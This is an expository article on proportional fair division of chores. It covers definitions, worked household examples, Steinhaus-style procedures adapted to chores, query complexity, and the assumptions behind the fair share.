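# Proportionality in the fair division of chores

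## Dividing chores and the fair share

Chore division is the problem of splitting unwanted tasks among the members of a group. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists study it as part of fair division, a field better known for dividing things people want, such as an inheritance or a cake. Proportionality is one of the oldest and simplest tests of fairness. For chores, it requires that no member carry more than an equal share of the total burden, as she judges it herself. A division among three people is proportional if each thinks her own load is at most a third of the total. The mathematician Hugo Steinhaus proposed the test in the 1940s for dividing a cake, and later authors reversed the inequality for chores.

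People also have to divide chores outside the home. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2025), in *Asymptotic Fair Division*, mention teaching loads and medical shifts. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, add cities that must share out noxious facilities and managers who must spread job cuts over their departments. Ma and Wu (2026), in *MMS Allocation for Chores with Item Disposals*, consider gig workers who divide up data annotation and content review on web platforms. The groups tend to be small even when there are many items to divide. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores*, cite figures for Spliddit, a public website that runs fair-division algorithms. The average problem there has about three participants and the largest on record has ten, while one problem involved roughly 1,400 items.

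### Agents, chores and costs

The group has n members, called agents, and there are m chores, which form the set M. Some papers swap n and m. For example, *Proportionally Fair Makespan Approximation* (Feldman, Garg and colleagues, 2024) treats chores as jobs and agents as the machines that process them, and uses m for the number of machines. An equal fraction of the burden is therefore 1/m in that paper, but 1/n in most papers on chores.

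Each chore is indivisible, so one agent does all of it. The literature describes a divisible chore as a bad cake that nobody wants to eat and that can be cut anywhere. Which model fits depends partly on how people describe the work. A week's cooking looks like one indivisible chore if one person has to plan and shop for it, and like seven smaller ones if the housemates are happy to change cooks every evening.

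Agent i's bundle, X_i, is the set of chores assigned to her, which may be empty. An allocation (X_1, …, X_n) assigns every chore to exactly one agent. In their survey *Algorithmic Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items*, Aziz, Li and colleagues (2022) call an assignment that leaves some chores out a partial allocation. Since each of the m chores can go to any of the n agents, there are n^m allocations, which is 81 for three agents and four chores, and about 3.5 billion for three agents and twenty chores.

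Each agent i has a cost function c_i, where c_i(S) is the burden that a set of chores S would put on her. These costs are subjective. Lin and colleagues list effort, inconvenience, expertise and time constraints among the factors that determine them, and people differ on all of these. Someone who likes to cook will assign a much lower cost to making the same dinner than someone who dreads it.

The usual further assumption is that costs are additive: the cost of a set is the sum of the costs of the chores in it,

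c_i(S) = the sum of c_i(e) over all chores e in S.

Under additivity, if Ana rates the burden of shopping at 2 and of laundry at 1, the burden of doing both is 3. The assumption is appealing largely because it is practical. Four chores make 16 possible bundles and twenty make more than a million, far too many for anyone to rate, but rating twenty individual chores is easy. According to Bogomolnaia and colleagues, websites like Spliddit chose additivity deliberately. Visitors divide 1,000 points among the items, and the site ignores interactions between items because asking about them is already hard with six items and hopeless with ten or more.

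Many papers give a chore a negative value, while others give it a positive cost. In the first notation, a chore of cost 3 has value −3 and every inequality is reversed.

### The fair share

Agent i's fair share is her cost for all the chores together, divided by the number of agents: c_i(M)/n. An allocation is proportional, or PROP for short, if every agent's bundle costs her at most her fair share:

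c_i(X_i) ≤ c_i(M)/n for every agent i.

An equal split justifies the fraction 1/n. If the group could cut every chore into n equal parts and each agent did one part of each, agent i would bear exactly c_i(M)/n. Bogomolnaia and colleagues treat this split as a default that each participant could in principle insist on, so nobody should end up worse off than under it. Indivisible chores cannot be split this way, but the equal split is still the benchmark for judging how they are divided.

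The same cost function appears on both sides of the inequality, so if Ana multiplies all her costs by ten, the cost of her bundle and her fair share both grow tenfold and the result stays the same. Only the relative sizes of her costs matter, which is why researchers often rescale each agent's costs to a common total, as Aziz and Li (2026) do in *On the Incompatibility of Weighted PROPX and Pareto Optimality for Indivisible Chores*. The test makes a separate comparison for each of the n agents, using only that agent's costs, and the allocation has to pass all of them.

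### A household of three

Ana, Ben and Cem share a flat and four weekly chores. Each of them has scored the chores privately, with these results:

| | Cooking | Bathroom | Shopping | Laundry | All four | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Cem | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

The totals are equal only to keep the arithmetic simple. Each fair share is 12/3 = 4.

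Suppose they go down the list without looking at the scores, so that Ana cooks, Ben cleans the bathroom, and Cem gets the remaining two chores. Ana then bears 6, Ben 6 and Cem 4 + 1 = 5. All three are over their fair share, even though the rota looks even-handed.

Suppose Ana shops, Ben cooks and does the laundry, and Cem cleans the bathroom. Ana's bundle costs her 2, Ben's costs him 2 + 1 = 3, and Cem's costs him 4. Nobody's cost exceeds 4, so the allocation is proportional. Cem's cost is exactly 4, which the definition allows. Ben does two chores while the others do one each, but proportionality depends on the cost of each bundle, not the number of chores in it.

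This is possible because the three dislike different things. Cooking is half of Ana's total burden but only a sixth of Ben's. Cooking alone costs Ana 6, so no proportional allocation has her cooking, and for the same reason Ben can never have the bathroom. Of the 81 possible allocations, seven are proportional. In another of these, Cem cooks, Ana takes the bathroom, and Ben shops and does the laundry, at costs of 3 to Ana, 4 to Ben and 3 to Cem. Proportionality separates acceptable allocations from unacceptable ones but does not rank the seven, so a group that wants a single answer needs some further way to choose.

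### One chore and two agents

In some simple cases, no allocation keeps everyone within their fair share. Suppose a household consists of Ana and Ben, and their only chore is cooking, which is a burden of 6 to her and 2 to him. Their fair shares are 3 and 1, so whoever cooks bears twice their fair share.

If two agents must divide a single chore, the one who receives it bears all of c_i(M), which exceeds her proportional share of c_i(M)/2 whenever c_i(M) is positive, however small. Aziz and colleagues use this example to show that exact fairness is often impossible with indivisible items, since it rules out both proportionality and envy-freeness (the requirement that no agent think another's bundle lighter than her own). Feldman and colleagues use it to show that a group that insists on either criterion in every case must allow monetary transfers.

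However the chores are divided into n bundles, agent i's costs for those bundles add up to c_i(M), so their average is her fair share. At least one bundle must therefore be acceptable to her. But several agents may find only the same bundle acceptable. With two agents and one chore, for example, one bundle contains the chore and the other is empty, and both agents can accept only the empty one.

The same difficulty can arise with a long list of chores if one of them is burdensome enough. Suppose the three flatmates are moving out, and each of them thinks that clearing the cellar is more than a third of all the work. Somebody has to clear it, and that person exceeds her fair share even if she does nothing else, so no proportional allocation exists.

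### Why a chore is not a good with a minus sign

The definition of proportionality carries over from goods to chores with a change of sign. Setting v_i = −c_i turns the condition into v_i(X_i) ≥ v_i(M)/n, the form that Aziz and colleagues use for both goods and chores. Chores still need their own theory because the rest of the problem changes more than this formula suggests.

Every chore must go to someone, whereas people can often throw a good away at no cost, as Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distribution of Chores with Information Asymmetry*. Without this rule the problem would disappear, because everybody could leave everything undone at a cost of zero. Ma and Wu relax the rule for tasks that a platform can defer or omit. They try to leave as few chores undone as possible, and they compute each agent's benchmark from the original list so that it does not shrink when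 a chore is dropped.

Goods and chores also differ in the empty bundle, which is the worst possible outcome for an agent who hopes for goods and the best for an agent who faces chores. This matters most when items are scarce. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem must divide two chores, dishes and bins, which cost Ana 1 and 5, Ben 5 and 1, and Cem 3 and 3. Each agent's fair share is 2. If Ana does the dishes, Ben takes out the bins and Cem does nothing, the allocation is proportional. If the same numbers were the values of two goods, at least one agent would get nothing and fall short of the fair share, however the goods were allocated. Manurangsi and Suksompong note that a proportional allocation never exists when there are fewer valuable goods than agents, but may exist when there are fewer chores than agents.

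Goods and chores also differ in how far an allocation can be from proportional. An agent who receives no goods gets zero, which is not a positive fraction of her fair share. An agent who does all the chores bears c_i(M), which is n times her fair share and the most she can bear in any allocation.

Chores can be correctly converted into goods, but negating their values is not enough. *Unified Fair Allocation of Goods and Chores via Copies* (Gafni, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that working two hours of a five-hour job is the same as being exempt from three. When Ana does the shopping, Ben and Cem each receive a valuable exemption from it. One chore among n agents therefore corresponds to n − 1 identical copies of a good. No agent may hold two copies, since being excused twice from the same task is worth no more than being excused once.

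Proportionality carries over exactly from chores to exemptions. In the household there are two exemptions from each chore, and Ana values all eight at 2 × 12 = 24, so her proportional share is a third of that, or 8. When she only shops, she is exempt from cooking, bathroom and laundry, which she values at 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, more than her share. With two agents there is one copy of each exemption, so giving a chore to one person amounts to giving an ordinary good to the other. With three or more agents, the copies and the restriction on holding them make this a different problem from the usual division of goods.

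Methods that work for goods can therefore fail for chores. One well-known method for goods chooses the allocation that maximizes the product of the agents' values. Gafni and colleagues recall that the result is efficient and that any agent's envy of another can be eliminated by removing one item from the other's bundle. The obvious counterpart for chores is to minimize the product of the agents' costs, but this is useless because the product is zero whenever any agent gets no chores. If Ben does all four chores at a cost of 12 while Ana and Cem do none, the product is 0 × 12 × 0 = 0, the lowest possible.

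The definition of the fair share assumes, among other things, that costs are additive and that every agent has an equal obligation. Its value as a standard of fairness depends partly on whether those assumptions hold. It also depends on how a limit on each agent's own burden compares with envy-freeness, which takes the other agents' burdens into account, and on how often real sets of indivisible chores can be divided so that everyone stays within the limit.

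## Steinhaus's problem, from cake to chores

Hugo Steinhaus started from a cake, which people can cut wherever they like, so he did not face the difficulty of a chore that nobody can split. He worked on the problem during the Second World War, when he belonged to the university of Lwów, a Polish city that is now Lviv, in Ukraine. He spent part of the war hiding from the Nazis and taught in underground schools, according to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics.

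Steinhaus treated division as a game, as Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* explains. Any number of players agree on rules for cutting the cake and handing out the pieces, and then follow them. Each of the n players must end up with at least 1/n of the cake by her own estimate. Under good rules, a player can secure this share whatever the others do, so she doesn't need to know their tastes or trust them to be honest.

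The mathematician Alan Taylor, whom Discover interviewed, credits Steinhaus with being the first to say that differences in taste make a division easier. If one person wants only the frosting and another wants everything else, both can have all they care about. Their shares, each valued by its owner, then add up to more than the whole cake. When tastes in chores differ, the burdens instead add up to less than the whole. In the household of Ana, Ben and Cem, the first proportional allocation gave them burdens of 2, 3 and 4, a total of 9, although each of them rates the full list at 12.

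Scientific American's *Your Half's Bigger Than My Half!* (1998) dates Steinhaus's solution for three people to 1944. He put the general case to two other mathematicians, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, who found a method for any number of people. Knaster also devised a procedure that uses sealed bids and money to divide indivisible things. MacTutor's *Knaster* gives the example of a family home inherited by three children. Steinhaus presented the work to the Econometric Society in Washington on 17 September 1947 and asked how few cuts such a division needs. The society's journal, *Econometrica*, published his four-page paper, *The Problem of Fair Division*, in 1948, and a paper in French, *Sur la division pragmatique*, followed in 1949.

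Steinhaus stated his rules in terms of a cake and a slice, and some of his other examples concerned land. Three decades later, Martin Gardner, an American writer on recreational mathematics, posed the reverse problem. In *aha! Insight* (1978), he asked how to fairly divide something undesirable, such as a list of chores. *Four-Person Envy-Free Chore Division* (Peterson and Su, 2002) credits him with introducing the problem.

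The mathematicians who took up Gardner's question mostly treated a list of chores like a cake, though the two don't look much alike. Peterson and Su assume that chores are infinitely divisible, arguing that people can divide a lawn as they would a cake and can share almost any other job by dividing the time spent on it.

In this model the chore is a line segment that the agents can cut at any point, such as a spot on the lawn or a moment in a shift. Costs are additive. Within any stretch of the segment, an agent can find a part with exactly half of the stretch's cost, or any other fraction of it, so no single point has a positive cost. If each agent's cost for the whole chore is scaled to 1, her fair share is 1/n.

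### One agent cuts and the others approve

The old rule of cut-and-choose gives a proportional division between two people. One agent cuts the chore into two parts she finds equally burdensome, and the other takes whichever part he finds less burdensome. By their own valuations, the cutter bears exactly half the burden and the chooser bears at most half, since the two parts cannot both exceed half for him.

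Steinhaus's method for three people, which mathematicians now call the lone divider, begins in the same way. One person cuts the cake into three pieces that are equal in her eyes. Each of the other two then names the pieces he would accept, meaning those worth at least a third to him. He accepts at least one, since three pieces that make up the whole cake cannot all be worth less than a third. What happens next depends on the answers:

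- If either of them accepts two or more pieces, the other one picks first, from the pieces he accepts. The more flexible of the two still has an acceptable piece left and takes it, and the divider gets the last piece.
- If both accept only one piece, there is at least one piece that neither of them accepts. The divider takes it. The other two put the remaining pieces back together and share them by cutting and choosing.

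For a chore, only the test for accepting a piece has to change. An agent now accepts a piece if it costs him at most a third of the total. The divider's share meets this bound because every piece costs her exactly a third. If the other two agents simply pick pieces, each takes one he has accepted, so their shares meet it too. Otherwise, the divider takes a piece that both of them rejected, and they merge the remaining pieces and divide them by cut and choose. Each thinks the divider's piece costs more than a third, so the remainder costs him less than two thirds, and cut and choose leaves him with at most half of that.

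Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem can split any of their four chores by time, and Cem is the divider. He needs no cuts, because cooking with laundry, the bathroom and shopping are each a burden of 4 to him. Ana accepts the bathroom, a burden of 3 to her, and shopping, a burden of 2. Ben accepts cooking with laundry, or shopping, each a burden of 3 to him. If Ben picks cooking with laundry and Ana picks shopping, Cem cleans the bathroom. This gives the allocation in which Ana, Ben and Cem bear burdens of 2, 3 and 4.

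Ana has more trouble as the divider. Cooking costs her 6 and her fair share is 4, so she has to split the cooking. One piece could be two thirds of the cooking, another the rest of the cooking plus the shopping, and the last the bathroom plus the laundry. Cem would bear 2, 5 and 5 for these pieces, so he accepts only the first and takes it. Ben would bear about 1.3, 3.7 and 7, so he takes the second piece. Ana is left with the bathroom and the laundry, at a cost of exactly 4. The divider always bears exactly her fair share, while the others often do better, so agents may want to draw lots for the role.

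Harold Kuhn extended the method to any number of agents in 1967. In the version for chores, the divider cuts n pieces, each of which she considers 1/n of the total burden, and every agent says which pieces she accepts. If the members of every group of agents together accept at least as many different pieces as the group has members, then by a theorem of Frobenius and König every agent can have a different piece that she accepts, and the procedure ends.

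Otherwise, take a stuck group with the largest possible shortfall of pieces. Everyone outside the group can have a different piece that she accepts and that nobody in the group accepts. If some of these outsiders had too few such pieces between them, adding them to the group would increase its shortfall, which is impossible. The divider is always outside the group, because she accepts all n pieces and so cannot belong to a stuck group.

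The outsiders take their pieces and leave. If k agents remain, each of them rejected every piece taken, so by her own measure each of those pieces is more than 1/n of the chore, and less than k/n of the chore is left. The k agents repeat the procedure on the remainder, where each of them considers an equal share to be less than 1/n of the original chore. At least one agent leaves in every round, so the procedure ends.

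### The last to enlarge

Banach and Knaster's method for dividing a cake, the last diminisher, puts the n people in a line. The first cuts a slice. The next person, in Steinhaus's words, "has now the right, but is not obliged, to diminish the slice", and so has everyone after him. The last person to touch the slice must take it and leave, and the trimmings go back to the cake. The others repeat the process with what remains until only two are left, who cut and choose. A player is sure of her share if she trims every slice she thinks is worth more than 1/n down to exactly 1/n. Either she leaves with a slice worth 1/n, or someone else leaves with a slice she thinks is worth at most 1/n.

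The same rule would not work for a chore, because the last agent in line could trim the piece to almost nothing and take it. Both the inequality and the adjustment have to change direction. The first agent marks off a piece of the chore, and each later agent may enlarge it by adding some of the chore that is left. The last agent to enlarge the piece takes it and leaves. If nobody enlarges it, the first agent takes it.

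An agent protects herself by enlarging any piece that is less than 1/n of the total work by her own measure until it is exactly 1/n, and by leaving every other piece alone. If she marks off the piece herself, she makes it exactly 1/n. If the whole remaining chore is less than 1/n by her measure, she adds all of it. If she left a piece too small, the agent who took it would do too little of the work by her measure, and too much would be left for everyone else.

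The claim is that if an agent plays this way, then whatever the others do, the chore that is left costs her at most k/n whenever k agents remain, including her.

1. At the start k = n, and the whole chore costs her 1, which is n/n.
2. If she takes the piece in some round, she was the last to set its size, so it costs her exactly 1/n, or less if she took everything that was left. She is within her fair share.
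3. If someone else takes the piece, it costs her at least 1/n by then. It cost her at least that much after her own turn, and later agents could only add to it. The remainder therefore costs her at most k/n − 1/n = (k − 1)/n, with k − 1 agents left, and the claim holds for the next round.
4. When two agents remain, the rest of the chore costs her at most 2/n. Cutting and choosing leaves her with at most half of that, or 1/n.

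Suppose the household lays its four chores end to end in the order cooking, bathroom, shopping, laundry, and every piece starts from the left. Ana marks off two thirds of the cooking, which costs her 4. This piece would cost Ben only about 1.3, so he extends it to all of the cooking and a third of the bathroom, which costs him 2 + 2 = 4. The enlarged piece would cost Cem a little over 4.3, so he leaves it unchanged, and Ben takes it.

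The remaining chores cost Ana 5 and Cem about 7.7, both below 8. Ana cuts them into two parts that cost her 2.5 each. One part is the rest of the bathroom and a quarter of the shopping, and the other is the rest of the shopping and the laundry. Cem takes the bathroom part, which costs him about 3.7, because the other would cost him 4. Ana, Ben and Cem end up with costs of 2.5, 4 and about 3.7, so nobody exceeds 4. Ben would rather have Ana's part, which would cost him 3.25, but the division is still proportional.

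### How many questions a fair division takes

Steinhaus's question about the smallest number of cuts is easy to answer if the agents work on a drawing. They can mark and re-mark the boundary of a piece on paper and cut only at its final position, so the method of the last enlarger needs at most n − 1 cuts. The main difficulty is finding out what the agents think, because each agent has an opinion on infinitely many possible pieces of a divisible chore and can be asked about only some of them.

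Researchers count these questions, or queries, in a model that goes back to Jack Robertson and William Webb and allows two kinds. In an evaluation query, an agent reports how much the stretch from x to y costs her. In a cut query, she receives a starting point x and an amount r, and reports the point y at which the stretch from x to y costs her exactly r.

A round of the last enlarger with k agents calls for up to k decisions, so a whole division takes up to n + (n − 1) + … + 2 of them, which is roughly n²/2. Each decision takes a fixed number of queries at most. In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a faster method for cake, which also works for chores. Suppose n is a power of two:

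1. Each agent marks the point that divides the chore into two parts of equal cost to her.
2. The group cuts the chore at a point with half of the marks on each side.
3. The agents whose marks lie left of the cut think the left part costs at least half, so they take on the right part together. The other agents take on the left part. (With a cake, each group would take the part that contains its own marks.)
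4. Each group of n/2 agents repeats the procedure on its own part, which costs every one of its members at most half of the total.

When n is a power of two, each agent is alone after log₂ n rounds with a part that is, by her own measure, at most 1/n of the chore. For other values of n, the agents cut the chore in proportion to the sizes of the two groups. With 1,024 agents, the halving method takes ten rounds of 1,024 marks, or 10,240 in total, while the last-enlarger method can take about 525,000 decisions.

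Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs had already shown that any method for proportional cake cutting among n agents needs at least a constant multiple of n log n queries in the worst case. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2017), in *On the Complexity of Chore Division*, proved the same bound for chores. Their proof turns a chore into a cake by exchanging cost and width. It takes the curve that shows how an agent's cost builds up from 0 to 1 along the segment and reflects it in the diagonal, which gives a new function of the same kind, called the dual. A wide part with a low cost under the original function corresponds to a narrow part with a high value under the dual, and a query about either function can be answered with at most two queries about the other.

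Now suppose that any stretch of the chore costs every agent at least half its width. In a proportional division, each part is then at most 2/n wide, because a wider one would cost its owner more than 1/n. The widths add up to 1, so at least a third of the agents receive a part that is at least 1/(2n) wide. Each of these parts costs its owner at most 1/n, so under the dual functions it is at most 1/n wide and worth at least 1/(2n). The procedure has in effect found an unusually valuable narrow piece for at least n/3 different functions.

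*On the Complexity of Chore Division* shows that the number of queries needed to find even one such piece grows, in the worst case, in proportion to log n. The proof uses functions built on a tree with log₃ n levels, in which every branch splits into three. Since there are at least n/3 such pieces to find, the total number of queries is at least a constant multiple of n log n.

The halving method therefore uses the fewest queries possible, up to a constant factor, and by this measure proportional division is as easy for chores as for cake. Envy-freeness takes more queries. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) proved in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* that any exact envy-free procedure needs at least on the order of n² queries in general.

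### When nobody can cut the chores

When chores cannot be split, learning the agents' preferences is simple, since each agent only has to rate the m chores, but a proportional division is no longer guaranteed. The procedures for a divisible chore all require an agent to produce a piece that is exactly the right burden for her, which she often cannot do with whole chores.

When chores cannot be split, cut-and-choose still guarantees the chooser a proportional share, but it no longer guarantees the cutter one. One of any two bundles must cost the chooser at most half of the total, so he can take that one. Suppose, however, that two agents face three chores that cost 1 each to both of them. The cutter can do no better than to put two chores in one bundle and one in the other. The chooser takes the single chore and bears 1, and the cutter bears 2, which is more than her fair share of 1.5.

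The lone-divider method fails in a similar way. Each of the other agents will still find at least one bundle acceptable, but the divider has to be content with any of them, so she must make n bundles of equal cost to her. In the household, Cem can make three such bundles from whole chores, but Ana and Ben cannot, because each has one chore that alone exceeds the fair share. In other households, the method can fail even if the divider can make equal bundles, because when two agents merge the remaining pieces, they have to cut and choose among whole chores.

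An agent who wants to enlarge a piece can only add whole chores to it. If she stops while the piece is, in her view, less than 1/n of the work and someone else takes it, she risks facing too much work later. If she adds one more chore, the piece may exceed 1/n in her view, and she may have to take it. Suppose she keeps adding chores until she thinks the piece is at least 1/n of the work. The agents who let the piece go are as safe as before, because they still think that whoever took it did at least 1/n of the work. The agent who takes it exceeds her fair share by less than the work in the last chore she added, so the excess is small if that chore is small but can be large otherwise.

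In the household the excess is large. With the chores taken in the same order as before, Ana offers cooking, which costs her 6. Ben thinks it costs only 2, so he adds the bathroom, bringing the piece to 8. Cem values the two chores at 7 and adds nothing. Ben has to cook and clean the bathroom, at twice his fair share, while Ana does the shopping at a cost of 2 and Cem does the laundry at a cost of 1. This household has proportional allocations, so the procedure can miss one even when it exists.

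Making every chore divisible, for instance by having people share it by the hour, gets around the problem as long as splitting a chore does not add to the work. Peterson and Su assume this when they write that "no value is destroyed or created by cutting or lumping pieces together". Two people can each mow half a lawn with little extra work if both have a mower. But someone who takes over a half-cooked dinner first has to work out what is already in the pot, so the two cooks together may spend more effort than one would have.

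## What the fair share assumes

When the flatmates used the last-enlarger method with whole chores, Ben ended up with a burden of 8, twice his fair share of 4. He has grounds to complain only if 4 is the right limit. The usual argument for that limit starts from what a group of people with identical tastes could promise one another, and it also depends on assumptions about how agents measure their burdens, what each owes the group, how burdens combine and which chores are on the list.

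### What identical people could promise each other

If the work is divisible, c(M)/n is the lowest limit on a member's burden that a group can promise knowing only that member's costs c and the number of agents n. When all n agents have the same costs, the costs of their bundles add up to c(M), so at least one agent bears c(M)/n or more, and the group cannot keep a lower promise. It can always keep a promise of c(M)/n, whatever its members' costs, by using one of the procedures for a divisible chore.

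Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2019) state this argument for Steinhaus's cake in *Guarantees in Fair Division*. They call such a promise a guarantee and say it matters most to people who dislike risk and know little about the others. They describe 1/n as "the weakest and least controversial test of fairness" in the cake-cutting literature.

The same reasoning applies well beyond cakes. In *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the economics of fairness, Thomson (2007) gives a general definition. Each agent's bound is how well off she would be if everyone else had her tastes and the division were efficient and treated equals equally. Thomson credits the idea to Louis Gevers and to Moulin, who called it the unanimity lower bound, and adds that Steinhaus's bound of 1948 can be understood in this way.

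Splitting every chore equally also leads to the same limit, provided the equal split counts as each agent's fallback. Thomson avoids a common name for the equal-split bound because it implies that agents are entitled to equal division, which he thinks may not be a legitimate assumption.

Neither argument proves that people with different tastes owe one another this limit. The missing step is that differences in taste should leave nobody worse off, which can be defended by what Thomson calls solidarity. When circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, the change should leave everyone at least as well off as before, or everyone at most as well off. Suppose three copies of Ana share divisible chores and bear 4 each. If Ben and Cem replace two of the copies, the differences in taste allow the group to save effort, so somebody can gain. If Ana's burden then rises above 4 while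 the others benefit, she alone is worse off because of a change she did not cause.

The fair share, however, is only a ceiling on each agent's burden. It doesn't determine who gets the savings, so an allocation is still proportional if Ana stays at 4 while Ben and Cem take the whole gain. In *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024) argue for limiting both what an agent can lose, which protects her from the others, and what she can gain, which protects the others from her. Proportionality has no counterpart to the second limit, so Cem could do nothing while Ana did the dishes and Ben took out the bins.

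With whole chores, the thought experiment gives a different number. Three copies of Ana would have to split chores that cost 6, 3, 2 and 1. One of them has to cook, so the lowest they can keep the largest individual cost is 6. The same is true for three copies of Ben, and only three copies of Cem can keep it to 4. This lowest achievable maximum is the minimax share, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin consider the correct version of the unanimity share for indivisible items. A group that applies the 1/n limit to whole chores is therefore using a standard that even identical people may be unable to meet, and it has to justify that standard by treating the equal split as an ideal.

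### Each agent's own scale

The test ignores the scale of an agent's costs, so *Almost (Weighted) Proportional Allocations for Indivisible Chores* (Li, Li and Wu, 2021) can set every agent's total to 1 "without loss of generality". Scale does matter when the costs of different agents are added together. *Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* (Sun, Chen and Doan, 2021) rescales costs in the same way when measuring how much a fairness requirement raises the group's total cost, so its totals depend on the assumption that doing all the chores would be equally bad for everyone.

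One argument for avoiding such comparisons is that nobody knows how to make them. Thomson lists the difficulties of measuring an agent's utility, choosing scales on which to compare people, and deciding how to compare them. Another is that comparisons can hurt the people who complain least. Suppose Ben minds every chore a tenth as much as his scores suggested, on a scale that everyone accepts. Each chore then burdens him less than it would anyone else, so a household that wants the lowest total burden will have him do all four, for a burden of 1.2. His fair share is 0.4, so proportionality rules this out. It also gives people no reason to exaggerate every chore equally, since Ana gains nothing by tripling all her scores.

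The objection is that some people really do suffer more. Moulin's *Fair Distribution* describes a principle of compensation, under which people disadvantaged through no fault of their own should get more resources so that they end up equally well off. His examples include extra food for a pregnant woman and extra help for a disabled person using public transport. Suppose Ana has injured her back, and every chore now hurts three times as much. Her costs are 18, 9, 6 and 3, and her fair share rises from 4 to 12. The same seven allocations remain proportional, and the lightest load any of them gives her is the shopping, at a cost of 6.

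The household could do better for Ana by comparing burdens directly. If she does only the laundry, Ben cooks and shops, and Cem cleans the bathroom, they bear burdens of 3, 5 and 4. In every allocation, someone bears at least 5. But Ben's burden of 5 exceeds his fair share of 4, so the allocation isn't proportional. The proportionality test doesn't account for Ana's injury, and under it Ben is also entitled to refuse the extra work that would relieve her.

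Which side is right depends on why an agent finds the chores so burdensome. Moulin's principle applies to differences the agent isn't responsible for, such as a back injury, but it may not apply to a strong dislike of housework. A list of scores doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Since the scores are private, agents can also falsify them. An agent gains nothing by scaling up every score, but can gain by changing their proportions. Ana cleans the bathroom in five of the seven proportional allocations. If she reports 5 for cooking, 5 for the bathroom and 1 each for shopping and laundry, instead of her true 6, 3, 2 and 1, the bathroom appears to exceed her fair share. Only two allocations still pass the test, and in both Cem cleans the bathroom while Ana does the shopping, with or without the laundry. Her true burden is 2 or 3, compared with 4 if she did the bathroom and the laundry.

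Lying also has risks. If Cem exaggerates the bathroom in the same way, all three agents appear to find it too much, and no allocation passes. If Ana takes the extra points from cooking and reports 3, 7, 1 and 1, cooking looks acceptable for her, and she may have to do it even though she really rates it at 6. If an agent reports honestly, any allocation that passes the test keeps her within her true fair share.

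The same point is sharper when money changes hands. *Fair Division with money and prices* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2022) analyzes an auction in which the highest bidder takes a whole set of goods and pays 1/n of her bid to each of the other n − 1 bidders. Only a bid equal to her true value guarantees a bidder at least 1/n of that value. With three bidders, someone who values the goods at 12 and bids 12 is sure of at least 4. If she bids 15 and wins, she pays out 10 and is left with 2. If she bids 6 and loses to a bid of 7, she receives about 2.3.

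### Equal obligations

The fraction 1/n is appropriate only if every agent owes the group the same amount of work. Otherwise, each agent i can have an obligation weight s_i, a positive fraction of the whole, with weights that sum to 1. The condition for proportionality becomes

c_i(X_i) ≤ s_i · c_i(M) for every agent i,

and s_i = 1/n gives back the original test. Li, Li and Wu mention people in leadership positions, who may have to take on more than their colleagues. Aziz and Li give the examples of university staff with different teaching duties and countries with different responsibilities for cutting carbon emissions.

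Suppose Ben spends half of every week elsewhere, and the flatmates agree that he owes half as much as each of the others. The weights are 2/5 for Ana, 1/5 for Ben and 2/5 for Cem, so their limits are 4.8, 2.4 and 4.8. The allocation in which Ben cooks and does the laundry no longer passes, because his burden is 3. If Ana takes over the laundry, the burdens are 3, 2 and 4, and everyone is within the new limits.

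The argument from identical people extends to this case. If Ana and Cem each count as two equal members and Ben as one, the household has five members. When the work is divisible, any proportional procedure for five agents gives each member at most a fifth of the total burden. Ana takes two members' pieces, so she bears at most 2/5. This works whenever the weights are fractions, and it suits agents that stand for groups. For example, a department with twenty teachers can count as twenty members and one with ten as ten.

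The fairness test takes the weights as given, but finding them is the harder problem. Besides compensation, Moulin discusses reward for past conduct, rights independent of the thing to be divided, and fitness, meaning that things should go to whoever can make the best use of them. Each of these could support different weights for national emission cuts. Weights based on past emissions, population, poverty or the cost of further cuts would favor different countries, so two governments can accept weighted proportionality and still disagree about how much each should cut.

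Weights can also help Ana, who has an injured back. In the allocation where she does only the laundry, she bears 1/12 of her total cost, while Ben and Cem bear 5/12 and 4/12 of theirs. This allocation is proportional if the weights are, for example, 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. The household still has to compare Ana's suffering with the others', but it does so when it agrees on the weights.

Fixed weights assume that a change in the total workload should be shared in proportion to the original obligations. In another model from Moulin's chapter, each agent is responsible for a certain amount of work, but the actual workload turns out to be different. Suppose three employees have agreed to work 10, 20 and 30 hours, and only 48 hours of work come in. Fixed weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 give them 8, 16 and 24 hours. The group could instead relieve everyone of 4 hours, leaving them with 6, 16 and 26. Both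 methods respect the original obligations, but only the first multiplies the workload by a fixed weight s_i. Aziz and Li found that unequal weights can also make it harder to combine fairness with efficiency.

### Costs that do not add up

Suppose the three flatmates have a dozen errands in the same street, and each minds only the trip into town. Any nonempty set of errands, including the full list, then has cost 1, so the fair share is 1/3. Whoever runs even one errand bears three times that share, so no allocation is proportional. Dividing the errands more finely doesn't help, because posting a single letter still takes a trip. The flatmates could not guarantee that everyone bears less than 1 unless they took turns or paid whoever went.

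Costs like these are subadditive, meaning that doing two sets of chores together costs no more than doing them separately. Sun, Chen and Doan prove that the minimax share is then always at least 1/n of the total cost. The costs of the n bundles add up to at least c(M), so the most costly bundle costs at least c(M)/n. With additive costs and divisible work, the minimax share equals the fair share. In the errand example, the minimax share is n times the fair share, so nobody could guarantee that everyone's cost would stay within the fair share.

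Using the minimax share instead can work very badly when agents' tastes differ. Li, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Chores*, consider submodular costs, a subadditive type in which a chore adds less to a large bundle than to a small one. They prove that for these costs no algorithm can always keep every agent's burden within a factor smaller than min{n, log m / log log m} of her minimax share. For additive costs, a factor of 13/11 is always achievable. They also study bin packing and job scheduling. Bin packing resembles running errands with a small car, where the cost of a set of errands depends on how many loads it fills.

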